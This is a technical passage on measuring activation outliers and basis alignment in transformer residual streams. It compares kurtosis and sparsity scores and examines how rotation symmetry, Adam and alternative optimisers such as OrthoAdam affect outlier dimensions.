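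The number of outlying values can differ greatly from the number of outlier coordinates. One 6.7-billion-parameter model had about 73 outlying values per token across the whole network, but only six outlier coordinates. A paper that reports "the number of outliers" should specify whether it counts values or coordinates.

A fixed threshold also works poorly across models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations as large as about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but a maximum of only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, reached in the final layers. A threshold of 6 is less than a thousandth of the peak in the first model and at least 15% of the peak in the second. Elhage and colleagues found that a wide range of thresholds gave similar results in their models, but those models came from a single codebase.

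A relative threshold avoids part of this problem. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) finds each coordinate's peak over all token positions. It selects coordinates whose peaks are more than three standard deviations above the average peak as candidates, and classes those over 50 times the average as massive. The largest peak was 412.5 in CogVideoX-5B and 45.4 in Wan2.1-1.3B, a ninefold difference, but relative to the median the peaks were 127 and 60 times as large, only about a twofold difference. The factor of 50 is still arbitrary, but it doesn't depend on the units of the activations.

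### Two directions of sparsity

Sparsity measures come from work on the brain and on signal processing, and they respond to how many values are near zero as well as to how large the biggest ones are. Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls developed a common one for the firing rates of neurons. Firing rates can't be negative but activations can, so one uses absolute values:

$$a(x) = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i |x_i|\right)^2}{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

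It is 1 when all magnitudes are equal and $1/d$ when only one value is nonzero, so a low score means high sparsity. Patrik Hoyer's measure runs the other way, from 0 for equal magnitudes to 1 for a single nonzero value:

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1},$$

where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\|x\|_2$ is the vector's length. Since $\|x\|_1/\|x\|_2 = \sqrt{d\,a(x)}$, one can calculate either score from the other. They always put two vectors of the same width in the same order, and reporting both adds no information. For a wide Gaussian vector, $a$ is $2/\pi$, or about 0.64. At a width of 1,000, $H$ is about 0.21.

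Both formulas can be applied to the activations of all neurons on one token or of one neuron across many inputs. The first use measures how few neurons are active on the token, which neuroscientists call population sparsity. The second measures how few inputs activate the neuron, which they call lifetime sparsity.

Activations can be sparse across neurons on each token without being sparse across tokens for each neuron, and vice versa. Suppose 50 neurons out of 1,000 are active on every token, with Gaussian values, and the other 950 never are. The activations on each token are then very sparse, with $a$ around 0.03, but no active neuron responds selectively, and each has an $a$ of 0.64 across tokens. Now suppose all 1,000 neurons are active together on 5% of tokens, again with Gaussian values, and silent otherwise. Each neuron then has an $a$ of about 0.03 across tokens, but the activations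 on every active token look like an ordinary Gaussian vector.

Neurons that all switch on together, with Gaussian values when active, can have high lifetime sparsity without any basis alignment. A rotation mixes Gaussian values with other Gaussian values on the active tokens and leaves the inactive tokens at zero, so the rotated coordinates are exactly as sparse across inputs as the original neurons. High lifetime sparsity is therefore evidence of alignment only if rotating the activations reduces it.

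### One comparison with every measure

Two artificial layers with $d = 1000$ show where the measures give conflicting results. In the outlier layer, 999 coordinates are independent standard Gaussians, drawn afresh for each token, and one coordinate is always 30. In the sparse layer, each neuron takes a standard Gaussian value on its own random 5% of tokens and is zero on the rest. The scores in the table are original calculations that assume a large number of tokens, no centring, and an average over random rotations.

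| Measure | Outlier layer | Rotated | Sparse layer | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-wise kurtosis | 226 | 3.0 | 59 | 3.0 |
| Channel-RMS kurtosis | 225 | 1.45 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Max-to-median ratio | 44 | 5.1 | undefined | 5.1 |
| Fixed-dimension ratio | 38 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Norm ratio $\rho$ | 0.47 | 0.012 | 0.13 | 0.012 |
| Values above 6, per token | 1 | 0.013 | 0 | 0 |
| Treves-Rolls, across neurons | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
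| Hoyer, across neurons | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Treves-Rolls, across inputs | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.63 |

In the outlier layer, the squares of a token's activations add up to about $900 + 999 = 1899$ and the fourth powers to about $810{,}000 + 2{,}997$, so the token's kurtosis is about $1000 \times 812{,}997/1899^2 \approx 225$. Small variations in vector length between tokens raise the average to 226. In the sparse layer, a token with $k$ active neurons has an expected kurtosis of $3d/(k+2)$. Averaging over $k$, which is usually between 36 and 64, gives 59.

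After rotation, both layers have a token-wise kurtosis of 3 and a max-to-median ratio of about 5, as any other activations of this width would.

Like channel-RMS kurtosis, the fixed-dimension ratio misses the sparse layer because every neuron has the same average size. Both scores approach 1 only in a large sample, because each neuron is active on few tokens and its measured size is noisy. With $n$ tokens, the channel-RMS kurtosis is about $1 + 59/n$, so 100 tokens would give about 1.6, which could be mistaken for a sign of a few mildly oversized neurons.

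The max-to-median ratio fails on the sparse layer for a different reason. About 95% of each token's values are zero, so the median is zero and the ratio is undefined. Adding a little Gaussian noise makes the ratio defined but not meaningful, because its value depends on the size of the noise. The ratio is about 350 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 and about 3,500 when it is 0.001, although the active neurons are the same in both cases. The same problem occurs after a ReLU even in an untrained network, because about half of the outputs are zero.

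Kurtosis ranks the outlier layer as more extreme, while both sparsity measures rank the sparse layer as sparser. But a sparsity score isn't a reliable way to recognise sparse layers, because one large coordinate can make a dense layer score as sparse. If the fixed coordinate were 300 instead of 30, the outlier layer's Treves-Rolls score across neurons, where lower means sparser, would fall to 0.013. That is below the sparse layer's 0.03, even though 999 of the outlier layer's 1,000 coordinates would be as dense as before.

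The limits on kurtosis work better here. In the outlier layer, $d\rho^2$ is about 225, so the largest coordinate accounts for nearly all of the kurtosis, whereas in the sparse layer it accounts for only about a third. Deleting the largest coordinate from each token and recomputing also separates the two, because kurtosis drops to 3 in the outlier layer but stays above 50 in the sparse layer.

Kurtosis and energy share can also disagree in trained networks. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) reports the kurtosis (standardised fourth moment) of activations in several layers of a fine-tuned transformer, along with the share of energy in the top 1%. Layer 4 and the final pooling layer both have a kurtosis of 73, but the top 1% holds 37% of the energy in layer 4 and 53% in the pooling layer.

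### How counting can mislead under rotation

Oddly, a random rotation increases the count of outlier coordinates in the outlier layer. Elhage and colleagues counted every coordinate that exceeded 6 at least once in a batch of 131,072 tokens. By that rule, the layer has one outlier coordinate before rotation, plus a small chance of a second from noise, and about 115 after.

The rotation spreads the value of 30 over all 1,000 coordinates, giving each a constant offset, typically about 0.95 in size. Some offsets are two or three times larger, and over so many tokens the noise occasionally pushes those coordinates past 6. So the rotated layer has far more outlier coordinates, although it has no alignment and only about one token in 75 contains a value above the threshold. The 20 to 60 outlier coordinates that Elhage and colleagues counted in a typical layer are therefore weak evidence of alignment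 by themselves. Their kurtosis measurements, with the rotated copy for comparison, are much stronger evidence.

The conditions of Dettmers and colleagues guard against this, since hardly any rotated coordinate would exceed 6 on 6% of tokens. But they also exclude the sparse layer at any scale, because none of its neurons is active on more than about 5% of tokens. This is true even if we multiply its activations by 3, so that each token has about two values above 6 and every neuron exceeds 6 on some tokens.

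### Choosing a measure and reporting it

Token-wise kurtosis, compared with a rotated copy, is the best single choice among these measures for detecting whether a layer is aligned at all, since it detects both artificial layers and has nearly the same baseline at every width. The max-to-median ratio is more useful for predicting trouble with low-precision arithmetic, as long as the median isn't close to zero. Channel-RMS kurtosis and the fixed-dimension ratio show whether the same coordinates are large throughout the data. Testing whether individual neurons are selective requires measuring sparsity across inputs, again compared with a rotated copy. All of these measures reduce a layer to one number, unlike the Spotlight Resonance Method, which measures how densely activations cluster around chosen directions.

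The published scores are often hard to compare because papers leave out details that change them. A complete report of an alignment score would include:

- The formula, with the order of averaging and whether it subtracts a mean.
- The layer, and the exact point within it. In one group of experiments He and colleagues measured the residual stream directly, and in another they measured the output of the normalisation layer that reads it. Learned scales can alter any of the scores between those two points. Even plain division by each token's size alters channel-RMS kurtosis, because it changes how much each token counts.
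- Whether the measurement comes before or after the nonlinearity. Gaussian inputs to a ReLU have a max-to-median ratio of about 5 at a width of 1,000, and the outputs may have none.
- The number of tokens and their positions, with the first position separate from the rest.
- The same score for a rotated copy of the activations, averaged over several rotations, and for the network before training.
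- The training step and the number of random seeds. He and colleagues found that outliers can grow and then shrink again during training, so two models measured at different stages may differ for that reason alone. They averaged some of their comparisons over three or five seeds.

With several seeds, one should compute the score for each trained network and then average the scores. Averaging the activations first would blur the outliers, because they can appear at different coordinates in different versions of the same network, as they do in the two published versions of BERT-base.

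## Which parts of a network and its training can tell one coordinate from another?

A high alignment score does not identify what favoured the standard axes. Testing every possible cause would take many training runs, but a symmetry argument narrows the list. Under certain conditions, training could produce an aligned residual stream only by chance. Any part of a real network that violates one of these conditions is a possible cause.

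### The argument, step by step

Let $\theta$ stand for all the parameters of a transformer. For a rotation $R$ of the residual stream, let $R\cdot\theta$ be the parameters after the compensating changes to every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. The argument needs three conditions:

- The loss is the same at $R\cdot\theta$ as at $\theta$, for every rotation $R$.
- The starting weights are isotropic, meaning that $R\cdot\theta_0$ is as probable a starting point as $\theta_0$.
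- The optimiser is rotation-equivariant, so rotating the starting parameters only rotates the whole training path.

If the loss has this symmetry, gradient descent is automatically equivariant. Rotating the stream rotates the list of parameters, and the gradient rotates with it, so $\nabla L(R\cdot\theta) = R\cdot\nabla L(\theta)$. One step from the rotated parameters is then

$$R\cdot\theta - \eta\,\nabla L(R\cdot\theta) = R\cdot\big(\theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)\big),$$

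which is the rotated version of the step from $\theta$. The same holds for every later step, provided both runs use the same batches of data. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, prove this for stochastic gradient descent under any rotation of the parameter space, and note that it also holds with momentum. In their general version the loss function rotates along with the parameters. The residual stream is the special case in which the rotated loss is the same function as before.

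If training from $\theta_0$ ends at $\theta_T$, then training from $R\cdot\theta_0$ ends at $R\cdot\theta_T$. The two starting points are equally probable, so the two trained networks are too. For every trained network with a huge value at coordinate 308, there are therefore equally probable networks with the same value along any other direction, and hardly any of those directions lie close to an axis. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) applies the same reasoning to the input coordinates of fully connected networks.

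This gives an exact prediction for token-wise kurtosis. Its average over training runs must stay the same under any rotation of the activations, so it must equal the rotation baseline of $3d/(d+2)$. A single run can deviate by chance, but if kurtosis is in the hundreds in run after run, at least one condition fails.

The argument holds for any text. Tokens enter the stream through learned embedding vectors, which rotate with it, so no property of the data can select an axis while all three conditions hold. Learned bias vectors also rotate with the stream. A fixed vector that the designers add to the stream, such as the sinusoidal position signal in the original transformer, does not rotate, so it violates the condition on the loss.

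### Where the conditions fail

The table below compares each operation's results on a vector of length 1 along an axis, $(1, 0)$, and on the same vector turned by 45 degrees, about $(0.71, 0.71)$. The vector holds activations, weights or gradients, depending on the row. If an operation treated all directions alike, its two results would differ only by the same 45-degree turn.

| Component | Condition it violates | Result for (1, 0) | Result for (0.71, 0.71) |
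|---|---|---|---|
| Per-channel normalisation scales of 2 and 1 | Loss | (2, 0), length 2 | (1.41, 0.71), length 1.58 |
| Mean subtraction | Loss | (0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Elementwise dropout of half the coordinates | Loss | (2, 0) or (0, 0) | (0, 0), (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) or (1.41, 1.41) |
| L1 penalty (sum of absolute values) | Loss | 1 | 1.41 |
| Independent uniform weights from −1 to 1 | Starting weights | Lengths up to 1 in this direction | Lengths up to 1.41 in this direction |
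| Clipping each gradient coordinate at 0.8 | Optimiser | (0.8, 0) | Unchanged |
| Rounding to one decimal place | Loss and optimiser | Exact | (0.7, 0.7), length 0.99 |
| Adam's first step | Optimiser | (1, 0) | (1, 1), length 1.41 |

The normalisation scales usually all start at 1, where they treat every direction alike. One can merge them into the next layer's weights, but training updates the scales and the weights separately. The gradient for the scale on coordinate $j$ depends on the activations of coordinate $j$ alone, so even plain gradient descent gives different coordinates different scales from the first step on.

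Mean subtraction is a much less likely cause. It removes a vector's component along the direction in which all coordinates are equal, and it treats all perpendicular directions alike. If nothing else violates the conditions, one can still rotate the whole network around this direction. A token's vector then consists of an offset shared by all coordinates plus a remainder equally likely to point in any perpendicular direction, so its expected centred kurtosis is exactly what a random basis gives. Mean subtraction therefore can't produce outlier dimensions on its own.

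Dropout sets random coordinates to zero during training and enlarges the others to compensate. This changes only the length of a vector along an axis, but usually changes both the length and direction of a vector along a diagonal. The kind of noise dropout adds therefore depends on whether a network stores a quantity in one coordinate or spreads it over many.

*On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) covers fully connected networks with independent starting weights. It states that gradient descent has full rotation symmetry if those weights are Gaussian, but only symmetry under reordering coordinates and flipping their signs if they follow another symmetric distribution. Uniformly distributed numbers have a kurtosis of 1.8, so a model with uniform starting embeddings would feed an aligned vector into its residual stream before any training, though the vector's tails would be unusually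 light.

Computers store each coordinate with a limited number of digits, so rounding also depends on the axes. Elhage and colleagues tested this in 2023 by multiplying the weights of a trained model by a random rotation and its inverse, as in the argument above. The loss changed by a tiny fraction of its total of about 3.02 nats (a unit of prediction error), and by much less than it differs between random seeds. They also trained a model with one fixed random rotation between the stream and all its layers, so that the layers computed in one set of axes and the stream added up their outputs in another. Kurtosis was almost exactly 3 in the stream's own axes, but in the layers' axes the tails were about as heavy as in an ordinary model. Alignment therefore doesn't require rounding in the running sum. Weights and gradients were still rounded in the layers' axes, so this experiment can't rule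 out that rounding as a cause.

Every operation in the table except mean subtraction is compatible with reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. This remaining symmetry maps axes to axes, which explains how a network can reliably develop outlier dimensions whose positions vary from run to run, as in the two published copies of BERT-base.

### Why ordinary weight decay is harmless

Weight decay keeps weights small, usually through an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. That sum is a squared length, so rotations don't change it. For example, it is about 1 for both $(1, 0)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$. An L1 penalty is 41% larger for the second vector than for the first, so it favours weights along the axes.

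AdamW, a common variant of Adam, uses "decoupled" weight decay, which multiplies every weight by the same number slightly below 1 at each step. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, points out that this commutes with rotations, so adding it doesn't change which optimisers are equivariant. If one instead adds an L2 penalty to the loss, the penalty's gradient goes through Adam's coordinate-by-coordinate division with the rest of the gradient. The result then depends on the axes because of the division, not the penalty.

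### The hidden layer of an MLP

Feed-forward layers (MLPs) differ from the stream because they apply an elementwise nonlinearity $f$ to their neurons. To rotate the hidden vector $z = W_{\text{in}}x$ without changing the network's output, we would need $f(Rz) = R f(z)$. ReLU doesn't satisfy this for most rotations, as we saw earlier with the vector $(1, -1)$. We can still reorder the neurons by swapping two rows of $W_{\text{in}}$ and the matching columns of $W_{\text{out}}$.

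Lau and Su (2026), in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, sort the weight matrices of language models by such symmetries to design an optimiser for each kind. An embedding matrix has a row for each vocabulary entry and a column for each stream coordinate, and they require its updates to respect reorderings of the rows and rotations of the stream coordinates. Reordering is the only relevant symmetry for the hidden neurons of SwiGLU layers, a feed-forward design that multiplies two sets of neuron values.

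One matrix can therefore have different symmetries at its two ends. The columns of $W_{\text{in}}$ correspond to stream coordinates and its rows to neurons. Even with Gaussian starting weights and gradient descent, the hidden layer can align with its neurons. The argument for the stream still holds because it never rotates the hidden layer. If all three conditions hold for the stream, an elementwise nonlinearity inside the layers can't align the stream with its coordinates, however strongly it aligns the hidden layer with its neurons. Isotropic activation functions, which rescale a whole vector according to its length, would extend the rotation symmetry to the hidden layer.

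### One Adam step in two sets of axes

After one step, Adam's bias-corrected averages equal the first gradient and its square. The first update is therefore

$$\Delta\theta = -\alpha\,\frac{g}{|g| + \epsilon},$$

taken coordinate by coordinate. Unless a coordinate's gradient is comparable to $\epsilon$ or smaller, this is very nearly $-\alpha$ times the sign of the gradient.

Take the gradient $(3, 1)$, and leave out $-\alpha$ to keep the numbers simple. The signs are $(1, 1)$, so Adam moves along the diagonal. Now describe the same gradient in axes turned by 45 degrees. Its coordinates become

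$$\left(\frac{3+1}{\sqrt 2},\ \frac{1-3}{\sqrt 2}\right) \approx (2.83,\ -1.41),$$

with signs $(1, -1)$. Turning this step back into the original axes gives $(1.41, 0)$. From the same gradient, Adam moves along $(1, 1)$ in one set of axes and along $(1, 0)$ in the other. Gradient descent gives $(3, 1)$ both times, because multiplying by a constant and rotating can happen in either order.

Taking the sign of each coordinate sends every gradient to a diagonal of the axes the software uses. With a much larger $\epsilon$, the update would be close to $g/\epsilon$, which is proportional to the gradient, and the choice of axes would matter much less. Later updates are no longer exact signs, but they still depend on the axes because squaring each coordinate doesn't commute with rotation.

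### Which optimisers are equivariant?

Singh studies a simpler symmetry related to the stream symmetry. Suppose a model uses two weight matrices $U$ and $V$ only through their product $UV^\top$. Replacing $U$ with $UQ$ and $V$ with $VQ$, for any orthogonal matrix $Q$, leaves the product unchanged, and each matrix's gradient $G$ becomes $GQ$. An optimiser that uses only the current gradient computes an update $\Phi(G)$, and the optimiser is equivariant if $\Phi(GQ) = \Phi(G)Q$ for every orthogonal $Q$.

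Singh proves that such a rule is equivariant if and only if it has the form

$$\Phi(G) = H(GG^\top)\,G$$

for some matrix-valued function $H$. The proof applies a 2021 result by Villar and colleagues to each row of the update. The matrix $GG^\top$ lists the inner products between the rows of the gradient, which rotations preserve. An equivariant rule may therefore mix the gradient's rows in any proportions that depend only on their lengths and the angles between them.

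One direction follows from $(GQ)(GQ)^\top = GG^\top$, since rotating $G$ then changes only the last factor. The converse uses a reflection that fixes every row of $G$ and reverses all perpendicular directions. This reflection leaves the gradient unchanged, so it must also leave the update unchanged, which means the update's rows are linear combinations of the gradient's rows. Two gradients with the same $GG^\top$ differ only by an orthogonal transformation, so the coefficients can depend only on $GG^\top$.

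A related result is that a rule cannot be rotation-equivariant if it applies one fixed nonlinear function $\phi$ to each entry of the gradient. If the gradient has a single nonzero row $(x, 0)$, rotating it by an angle $\vartheta$ produces an entry $x\cos\vartheta$. Equivariance then requires $\phi(x\cos\vartheta) = \phi(x)\cos\vartheta$ for every angle, which forces $\phi$ to be linear and so rules out the sign function, for example.

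Most practical optimisers also use past gradients, so they need separate proofs. Singh sorted nine optimisers and tested each on recovering a $40 \times 40$ rank-3 matrix from 462 random linear measurements. Many matrices fit the measurements perfectly, so the result depends on which one the optimiser reaches. The table gives the mean relative error over three seeds at each method's best learning rate.

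| Optimiser | Main operation on the gradient | Equivariant | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Sets the nonzero singular values of its running average to 1 | Yes | 0.000 |
| Gradient descent | Multiplies it by a constant | Yes | 0.131 |
| Scalar-Adam | Divides its running average by one shared number | Yes | 0.201 |
| Shampoo | Multiplies it on both sides by matrices built from past gradients | Yes | 0.286 |
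| Lion | Takes the sign of a running average | No | 0.425 |
| Signum | Takes the sign of a simpler running average | No | 0.445 |
| RMSProp | Divides each entry by its own typical size | No | 0.527 |
| Adafactor | Divides each entry by a size estimated from row and column totals | No | 0.543 |
| Adam | Divides a running average of each entry by that entry's typical size | No | 0.573 |

The two groups separate cleanly here, but equivariance doesn't determine the error. On larger matrices, Shampoo with a fixed setting did worse than Adam at four of five sizes, while signum recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its step size shrank over a longer schedule. Singh also tried a version of Adam with one shared step size per row of $U$ and $V$, which restores the symmetry but still lets different rows move at different speeds. It closed only about 30% of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam,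 so most of Adam's disadvantage on this problem comes from its uneven step sizes rather than from breaking the symmetry.

In a more direct test, Singh took 12 instances of the problem and started Adam on each from the original factors, from a copy with reordered and sign-flipped coordinates, and from four randomly rotated copies. Both changes moved the parameters about the same distance. The reordered copies led to the same fitted matrix to within rounding error, but the rotated ones changed it by 33% on average. Under gradient descent and scalar-Adam, neither change affected the result. Adam's error was about the same in the rotated axes as in the original ones, as expected, since the Gaussian starting weights had no preferred axes.

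Gradient clipping also depends on the axes when it is applied to each coordinate separately. FlowAdam, an earlier optimiser by Singh and a co-author, clips one of its inputs this way. Clipping that input's overall length instead doesn't depend on the axes, and this change lowered the error from 0.347 to 0.219. FlowAdam as a whole still depends on the axes because of its Adam-style division.

These results have to be applied to the residual stream one matrix at a time, because the stream's coordinates are the columns of some matrices and the rows of others. Adam with one step size per row would respect rotations of the stream in $W_{\text{in}}$, where each row belongs to a neuron, but not in $W_{\text{out}}$, where each row belongs to a stream coordinate. Muon and the pure form of Shampoo respect rotations in both cases, but versions of Shampoo that use Adam's step size for each entry do not.

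People who train with Muon commonly keep Adam for the embeddings and the output layer, as Singh did in the transformer experiments. Those matrices write to and read from the residual stream directly, so a model "trained with Muon" may still violate the condition on the optimiser. This matters when researchers swap optimisers to look for the cause of alignment.

### Rotated twins in attention heads

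Attention contains the same kind of product. A head compares tokens $x_i$ and $x_j$ through the score $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. Multiplying both matrices on the left by the same orthogonal matrix leaves every score unchanged.

Singh trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function with different weights, because one model in each pair had a random rotation in each head. Both received the same data in the same order. Control pairs differed only by a random perturbation of size $10^{-7}$, to show how far rounding-sized differences grow by themselves. The models had two layers, four heads, a width of 64 and no biases, and were trained to add numbers modulo 47.

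With Adam, the outputs of the rotated pair differed by a relative distance of 0.0036 after one step, compared with about $3\times10^{-7}$ for the control pair. When training ended after 1,500 steps, the distance was 0.77 for the rotated pair and 0.000016 for the control pair. The products $W_Q^\top W_K$ in the rotated pair differed by 56%. These products don't change under the rotation, so the two models had learned different attention patterns, though they were about equally accurate. With gradient descent and scalar-Adam, the rotated pairs differed only by rounding error.

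With Muon, the rotated pair ended 0.85 apart and the control pair ended 0.87 apart. Small numerical differences grow under Muon in this setting whether or not the weights are rotated, so without the control, the rotated pair's distance would have looked like a clear failure.

The Adam result also held in a six-layer model trained on text. The rotated copies differed by 0.0022 to 0.0024 after one step and by about 0.36 at the end of training, although their final losses on held-out text were nearly the same (1.579 and 1.585).

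This is strong evidence that Adam's path depends on the axes inside real attention heads, but it doesn't measure basis alignment. The experiments compare fitted matrices and model outputs, not activation kurtosis, and two rotated copies could learn different functions while the activations of both have a kurtosis of about 3. Singh's symmetry also concerns directions inside a product of two weight matrices, whereas the stream symmetry involves every layer at once.

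### From possible causes to actual ones

Violating a condition allows alignment but doesn't guarantee it. LayerNorm, for example, violates the condition on the loss in two ways, by using a separate scale for each coordinate and by subtracting the mean. When Elhage and colleagues replaced it with single-scale RMSNorm, the model performed equally well and the tails of its activations were, if anything, heavier, so LayerNorm was not necessary for alignment in that model. Because the model was still trained with Adam, the experiment can't show whether LayerNorm would cause any alignment in a network trained with an equivariant optimiser.

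The size of the effect can also change while its possible causes stay the same. In another of their models, Elhage and colleagues inserted a different random rotation at every point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Every layer's weights were still trained with Adam, but the stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3, and the inputs to the feed-forward layers, measured in each layer's own axes, had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers. Elhage and colleagues suggest that large outliers appear when many layers share the same axes and reinforce one another. The symmetry argument doesn't show how much this sharing matters.

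An optimiser can also depend on the axes without producing outliers. Maes and colleagues measured how this dependence affects training speed by rotating the gradients given to Adam and rotating its updates back. Mixing all the parameters in one rotation slowed training by 16% for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model and by 96% for a small vision transformer. When each rotation mixed only the weights leading into one output neuron, neither model did worse, and GPT-2 improved slightly. In layers that read from the stream, each neuron's incoming weights have one entry per stream coordinate, so Adam seems to gain little speed from the stream's axes there, although it could still align activations with them as a side effect.

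Adam's first step even pushes kurtosis the wrong way. Consider one layer that writes to the stream and a batch with a single token. If $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to the stream and $h$ holds the layer's hidden activations, then the gradient for $W_{\text{out}}$ is $\delta h^\top$. Its signs are $\operatorname{sign}(\delta)\operatorname{sign}(h)^\top$, so for the same input the step changes what the layer writes by

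$$-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\delta)\sum_j |h_j|.$$

Every coordinate of this change has the same magnitude, except any with zero gradient, so the change has a kurtosis of 1, well below the random baseline. Outlier dimensions arise when a few coordinates grow larger than all the others. Any contribution from Adam must therefore build up over many steps, through differences in how steady each coordinate's gradients are or through interactions between layers.

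## Does replacing Adam remove the alignment?

In most published comparisons, the residual stream loses nearly all of its alignment when researchers replace Adam or run it in rotated axes. There are exceptions, including one that the symmetry argument doesn't explain.

### Rotating the layers but keeping Adam

Elhage and colleagues used Adam in all their 2023 experiments, so they tested its role only indirectly. They ran the experiments partly to check a suggestion by Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein that limited numerical precision causes the alignment. Computers lose digits when they add a small number to a much larger one, so a network might benefit from keeping features of very different sizes in separate coordinates.

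As we saw, rotating a trained model barely changed its loss, and a model trained with one shared rotation between the stream and its layers had heavy tails only in the layers' axes. The second result follows almost entirely from algebra. If every layer reads $Rx$ and everything it writes passes through $R^\top$, then

$$x \leftarrow x + R^\top W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}} R x).$$

Writing $y = Rx$ turns this into

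$$y \leftarrow y + W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}}\, y),$$

which is an ordinary transformer with $y$ as its stream. In exact arithmetic, the weights get the same gradients as in the ordinary model and follow the same path under any optimiser. We should therefore expect heavy tails in $y$ and a token-wise kurtosis of about 3 in $x$ whatever causes the alignment, unless the cause is rounding in the stream itself. Apart from ruling out this kind of rounding, the experiment can't help us choose between explanations.

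The model with independent rotations, which had hardly any heavy tails, is more informative. If layer $\ell$ has its own rotation $R_\ell$, it effectively multiplies the stream by $W_{\text{in}}R_\ell$, but Adam still rescales the entries of $W_{\text{in}}$. In the stream's coordinates, Adam therefore uses a different random set of axes in every layer, although the architecture can represent the same functions as before.

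Both rotated models also performed as well as the ordinary one. Their losses differed slightly early on, but after about a billion tokens Elhage and colleagues considered the remaining differences noise. They concluded that alignment is a side effect of training and that the network doesn't need it.

These results are consistent with Adam as the cause, but also with rounding in the weights or gradients. Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam because they had ruled out other explanations, but acknowledged that an unidentified mechanism could also be involved.

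### Training without Adam

The obvious next experiment is to train the same transformer with SGD, but SGD trains transformers slowly. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves SGD out of its language-model comparisons for this reason. With the same number of steps as Adam, SGD produces a worse model, and a lack of outliers might only mean that the network hasn't learned much yet. Giving SGD enough steps to catch up avoids this problem, but then the two runs differ in length.

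An informal experiment used the second approach with a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 by the end of training with Adam, but stayed at about 0 throughout with SGD plus momentum (a running average of past gradients). SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

Because the SGD model matched the Adam model's loss, undertraining can't explain the result. The extra steps are a poor explanation too, because excess kurtosis never rose during the SGD run. But the experiment used only one small model and unusually simple text, and SGD differs from Adam both in how it treats axes and in that it lacks separate step sizes for different parameters.

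Kaul and colleagues compared more optimisers on a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model. All the models below have no biases and use single-scale RMSNorm and softmax-1, a modified attention function that lets a head's weights sum to less than one. Kurtosis is calculated for each token, with centring, and averaged over layers.

| Optimiser | Steps | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
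| Adam | 40,000 | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| RMSProp | 40,000 | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
| SGD with momentum | 320,000 | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | 320,000 | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| OrthoAdam | 40,000 | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |

RMSProp is roughly Adam without the running average of the gradient. Training with it gives activations half the kurtosis that Adam does, but this is still far above 3. Momentum alone doesn't account for the other half, since SGD with momentum gives a kurtosis of only 5.0.

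The plain SGD row is weak evidence because its perplexity is much worse than Adam's. SGD with momentum is a better comparison. After eight times as many steps, it predicted text better than the Adam model in the table, so undertraining can't explain its low kurtosis. The longer schedule is also an unlikely explanation, because Adam's outliers don't fade with more training. The 768-wide softmax-1 model was trained with Adam for the same 320,000 steps and still had a kurtosis of 144 after the first token.

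A score of 5.0 is still too high for a random basis, though. At a width of 768, a randomly rotated vector scores about 2.99, with a standard deviation of about 0.18, so plain SGD's 3.2 could be chance but 5.0 almost certainly isn't. Since SGD with momentum is equivariant and the normalisation has a single scale, some other part of the training must have favoured the standard axes slightly. It is hard to tell whether this small excess would reappear in other runs because the paper reports one value per configuration.

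### OrthoAdam

Kaul and colleagues wanted an optimiser with Adam's speed that produces activations like SGD's. Their solution, OrthoAdam, runs Adam in randomly rotated axes. Before training, it draws an orthogonal matrix $Q$ for each parameter matrix, whose entries it treats as one long vector. The matrices then stay fixed. At every step, the optimiser does the following:

1. It computes the gradient $g_t$ as usual and rotates it to get $\bar g_t = Qg_t$.
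2. It updates Adam's two running averages with $\bar g_t$ and its elementwise square.
3. It calculates Adam's usual step $\bar s_t$ from these averages, including the division coordinate by coordinate.
4. It rotates the step back and updates the weights with $\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, Q^\top \bar s_t$.

Unlike methods that rotate the activations, OrthoAdam leaves the network itself unchanged and adds no computation at inference.

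OrthoAdam still has preferred axes, defined by $Q$, so it isn't equivariant for any fixed $Q$. But if $Q$ is uniformly random, rotating it doesn't change its distribution. The optimiser therefore treats every direction in the stream alike when averaged over draws of $Q$, and the symmetry argument applies to this average. Each parameter matrix also has its own $Q$, so the layers don't share a set of axes, much as in Elhage and colleagues' model with independent rotations.

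This makes OrthoAdam a more specific test than SGD. It keeps Adam's running averages and division, and reaches nearly the same perplexity after the same number of steps, but kurtosis falls from 140 to 3.0. Adaptive step sizes therefore produce the outliers only when they act along axes that line up with the stream's coordinates.

The result also holds in longer runs. For the 130-million-parameter model with softmax-1, changing Adam to OrthoAdam lowered kurtosis on tokens after the first from 144 to 7.3. For the larger models, Kaul and colleagues changed the optimiser and the softmax together, and kurtosis on these tokens fell from 162 to 3.1 at 350 million parameters and from 352 to 3.0 at 1.4 billion. The larger models ended up closer to the random baseline than the small ones did.

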